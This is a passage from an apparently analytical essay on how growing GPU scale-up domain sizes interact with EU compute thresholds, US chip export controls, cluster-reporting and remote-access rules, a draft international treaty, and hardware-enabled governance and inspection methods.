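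Sixteen separate NVL72 racks hold the same number of GPUs as one large domain and could do the same work. If the large domain made training 1.3 times as fast, the 50-day run would take 39 days and cost less, but the model would still have used 10²⁵ operations and the law would still cover it. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.21 per GPU-hour, 50 days on 1,152 GPUs costs about $3 million, so many companies can already afford to train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk.

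### The bandwidth limit of 2022

The first US export limits aimed at AI chips came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it passed two tests. One was bandwidth. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, counting both directions and leaving out memory. The other was a score that the bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP):

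TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The TPP limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, because it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth threshold. Nvidia then made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which kept their computing speed but had only 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth.

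The limit of 600 gigabytes per second affected the links inside a scale-up domain but not the scale-out network. It counted both directions together, so it equaled 2,400 gigabits per second each way, six times the speed of a 400 Gb/s network card. Chinese companies could still connect thousands of H800s over InfiniBand.

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, is the best evidence of the limit's effect. The slower links changed how engineers divided the model but did not stop them from training it.

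### Why the limit now concerns density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests with simpler ones. A chip now falls in the main controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its bandwidth, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips.

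Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau made the change to cover chips that fell outside the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. One official said the density test was meant to stop companies from combining weaker chips to "achieve similar performance".

That concern grows with the size of a domain. A limit on each chip tells regulators less about a whole system when a manufacturer can link many weaker chips well, as Huawei did with 384 of its accelerators. But the density test still makes such a system expensive. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has a TPP of:

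72 GPUs × 17,500 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 10.1 million

At a density just below 5.92, the same total takes 1.7 square metres of silicon. The rack's GPUs have about 0.12 square metres, assuming each has two dies of the largest printable size. A company using the less dense chips would need about 14 times as much silicon, and probably far more power. Optical links could help those chips work together but could not remove this disadvantage.

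After the 2023 change, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It had a TPP of about 2,400, roughly half the A100's, but the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth as an H100. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement, which came in a letter to Nvidia, made bandwidth between chips a criterion again.

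The next change, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, again set no limit on the links between chips. Under the rule, officials consider exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller's total shipments of the product to the two destinations may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. The rule applies the same technical limits to a chip for an eight-GPU server as to one for a 1,152-chip domain, although a domain of that size built from chips just under the TPP limit would have as much total performance as 2.4 Vera Rubin racks.

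One bandwidth test seems to remain on a less restrictive list. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* quotes the 2022 entry, which covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. The 2023 rule made only a conforming change to this entry. The bandwidth test has little effect on AI chips because every recent one already meets the speed threshold.

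An older entry on the US control list, 4A003.g, could matter more to optical domains. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second per link, and it exempts internal connections such as backplanes. The copper inside an NVL72 is plainly internal, but links between eight racks look external, even though the racks work as one machine. A single 200 Gb/s lane carries 25 gigabytes per second, which is well above the threshold. The bureau may have to decide whether "internal" means inside one cabinet or inside one domain.

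### What counts as one cluster?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report large computing clusters to the government. It defined a cluster by three conditions:

- The machines are in a single data centre.
- Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connect them, directly or through other machines.
- Together they can theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

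In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that would have raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

Larger domains would not have changed what the order covered. A Rubin GPU's scale-out connection runs at 1,600 gigabits per second, far above either limit, so all the racks in a data centre would count together whatever the size of their domains. One domain of 1,152 GPUs, each as fast as a GB200, would have 6% of the required 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold would take 20,000 such GPUs, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilization.

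A definition with a much higher link speed would make cluster size depend on domain size. Suppose it counted only GPUs joined at more than 5,000 gigabits per second. A Rubin GPU sends 14,400 gigabits per second inside its domain, so 1,152 GPUs in one domain would count as a single cluster, while the same number in 16 separate NVL72 racks would count as 16 small clusters. The two systems could train much the same models, so a rule that used domain bandwidth to separate large clusters from small ones would mostly measure how Nvidia packages its products.

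Legislators who want to use bandwidth anyway have to define what they are measuring. The 2022 chip limit applied to bandwidth in both directions combined, while network engineers usually count one direction. A figure in gigabits per second could refer to a port, a network card, a GPU or a whole server. "Machine" is also unclear, because an NVL72 has 18 trays with their own processors but runs as one domain. NVL576 would extend that domain to eight racks.

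In Google's pods, software can join two blocks of chips that had no direct link ten seconds earlier, so it is unclear which chips a rule should count as connected. The 2022 rule dealt with a similar problem by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed bandwidth. A cluster definition could use the same wording and count every chip that the installed equipment can connect.

Large domains would generally meet the condition that the machines be in one data centre, because they need too much bandwidth to span distant sites. Some training runs do not meet it, because companies already spread them over several sites.

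### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The current cluster rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

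The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule is meant to close a loophole in the limits on shipping chips. Before the rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the loophole to 2009, when the bureau concluded that providing cloud computing was not an export.

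Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre outside its scope later begins to serve such customers above the threshold. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

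Dividing the threshold by eight bits gives 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of 300 GB200s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One Vera Rubin rack is therefore just below the threshold, and two are well above it. Nvidia quotes a higher speed for running finished models with 4-bit numbers, and if that figure counts, a single rack exceeds the threshold. An NVL576 with GPUs at least as fast as Rubin would have at least 81 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Eight separate Vera Rubin racks would also reach that total.

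The definition of linked data centres depends on the purpose of their connections, not the speed. Two sites that share work over ordinary long-distance fibre can qualify, so optical NVLink would make no difference. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on both the threshold and how the bureau adds sites together. The comment period runs until January 2027, so either may change.

The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That scheme also counted total performance. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exemption for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, which is about 1,700 H100s, however large the domains they are connected in. The scheme would also have controlled the weights of some models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

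### A draft treaty with a much lower threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes international monitoring of every "covered chip cluster" more powerful than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network.

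The thresholds are easier to compare in the same units. The table assumes 8-bit operations throughout and 40% utilization.

| | Operations per second | GB200s needed | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 | 25 years |
| US remote-access rule | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 300 | 193 days |
| One domain of 1,152 GPUs | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 50 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ | 20,000 | 3 days |

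The draft lists the GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as examples of covered clusters. Two Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit, so a multi-rack domain would exceed it many times over whether inspectors treated it as one unit or eight. The definition also does not depend on the kind of link, because meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. The drawback of the low threshold is that inspectors would have to monitor a huge number of small systems, including many that only run finished models.

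### Chips that work at full speed only in a fixed group

Two reports from January 2024 propose putting a limit in the hardware. An exporter could then sell powerful chips that work well in small groups but that the buyer could not combine into a large training cluster. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research institute RAND call this a "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They saw it as a way to allow some exports that would otherwise need a licence. Aarne, Fist and Withers discuss related controls in *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

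In outline, such a system would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that proves its identity.
2. Before the sale, the manufacturer or a regulator fixes the list of chips in each group.
3. When two chips open a connection, each checks the other's identity against the list.
4. Members of the same group communicate at full speed. Traffic to any other chip runs at a low, capped rate.

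The proposal relies on the gap between tasks that need a few chips and tasks that need thousands, which was wide in 2024. Most domains had eight GPUs, and eight H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could therefore allow groups as large as a normal server and still be confident that nobody would train a frontier model on one.

Each increase in domain size narrows this gap. The table again assumes 40% of peak 8-bit speed.

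| Largest permitted group | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 50 years | 500 years |
| 72 GB200s | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 230 days | 6.3 years |
| 576 GPUs at Rubin's speed | 29 days | 287 days |
| 1,152 GPUs at Rubin's speed | 14 days | 144 days |

The group in the last row is about 1,270 times as powerful as the group in the first. Larger domains account for a factor of 144 and faster chips for a factor of nine. Memory would no longer be an obstacle either, because a group of 1,152 Rubin GPUs could hold a model of more than 16 trillion parameters during training, while eight H100s can hold about 32 billion.

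If 576 or 1,152 GPUs became the normal size of a commercial system, a regulatory limit that allowed the whole domain would let the buyer train a model above the EU threshold within a month. A smaller limit would split the product customers had paid for and make the optical links between its racks useless.

Google's customers are already in this position. The full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips can perform up to 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and could reach 10²⁵ operations in about a week. A fixed group the size of a pod would hardly restrict anyone, and a smaller one would prevent Google from linking whichever blocks are free.

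A regulator could keep the limit at 72 GPUs. On current evidence, this would have little effect on most buyers' training, because even Nvidia's engineers rarely use expert groups of more than 64 on its racks. Companies that process very long prompts might lose more. But the group's computing power would still grow as chips improve, since 72 Rubin GPUs are three and a half times as fast as 72 GB200s.

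Limiting the group's total performance instead would solve that problem, but a fixed limit would become too strict as chips got faster. A limit equal to the performance of an eight-GPU H100 server would have seemed generous in 2023. One Rubin GPU has almost nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so it would exceed that limit by itself, and no group of Rubin GPUs would be allowed.

Repairs would also be harder. In a domain of 576 GPUs, one fails every five to nine days at the rates described earlier, and its replacement has to join the group. The authority that controls the list would need to approve a change to each domain about once a week, or approve spare chips in advance. Faster approval would be convenient for operators but would give the authority less time to check each request.

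More generally, the cap on outside traffic may become too loose even if it blocks today's training methods, because engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication between groups of chips. But a very low cap might interfere with ordinary uses, such as loading a model or sending data between the groups that process prompts and those that generate answers.

The limits of copper and of single-layer switching have so far helped achieve this proposal's aim by keeping Nvidia's domains small. If optics and a second layer of switches remove those limits, regulators would have to rely entirely on the chip's security.

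RAND's researchers also describe offline licensing, which suits large domains better. A chip would need a new digital licence after a set amount of use, and the issuer could refuse to renew it. Because the licence limits how much work each chip does, it would have the same effect in a domain of eight GPUs as in one of 1,152. Offline licensing also requires secure hardware and regular contact between the chip's owner and the issuer.

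### Would larger domains be easier to inspect?

Larger domains would give inspectors fewer systems to list. But if an agreement limits total computing power, inspectors still have to count the GPUs, which takes the same effort whatever the size of the domains.

Inspectors could tell fairly easily that, say, eight racks were built to work as one domain, because thousands of fibres run from each rack to the spine switches, far more than a scale-out network needs. This wiring is much harder to hide than a software setting.

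Cabling shows what a system can do, but inspectors can't tell from it whether a domain is training a model or serving customers. Optical circuit switches can also change the pattern of connections without anyone touching a cable. Inspectors would therefore need records from the machines as well. Nvidia's software already reads a domain identifier from each GPU at startup, which could show how the operator has grouped the chips. But the operator controls that software, so inspectors would want a secure way to confirm the readings.

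Finding an undeclared system would be no easier. Many ordinary data centres can supply the 2 megawatts that an eight-rack domain would draw. A single domain inside an existing building is not visible from space, unlike the leading companies' gigawatt campuses.

### Optics as a point of oversight

So few companies make co-packaged optics (CPO) in volume that a government could try to monitor the supply. Each full-bandwidth NVL576 needs 5,184 optical engines, so a country that imported 50,000 engines could equip at most nine systems. Regulators could compare this figure with declared GPU purchases and ask about any mismatch.

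A count of engine shipments would give only an upper limit, because the same kind of engine also goes into scale-out switches. A regulator that saw only that count could mistake a cluster like Lambda's, which has ordinary 72-GPU domains, for a large domain.

A more serious problem is that large domains don't require CPO. Google and Huawei built theirs with pluggable modules, which many companies make. Several of the largest manufacturers, including Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, so the United States and its allies could not use these modules to limit domains in China. Restrictions on CPO might make a Chinese system use more power and cost more, but Huawei has already accepted both to build a larger domain.

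AI chips are better than optics for controlling total computing power. Their supply is also concentrated, every system needs them however it is connected, and one large chip accounts for far more computing power than one optical engine. Optics could at most provide a second check on the size of domains, and that check would weaken as more optics suppliers entered the market.

For Nvidia's systems, a regulator could learn more from tracking switch chips than from tracking optics. By the earlier calculation, joining eight racks at full bandwidth raises the number of switch chips per GPU by at least half. Nvidia designs all of these chips, and a domain needs them whether its racks use pluggable modules or CPO. A regulator with access to Nvidia's sales records could therefore estimate, before the racks were running, which customers were building large domains. The method would not work for Google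 or Huawei, which design their own networks.
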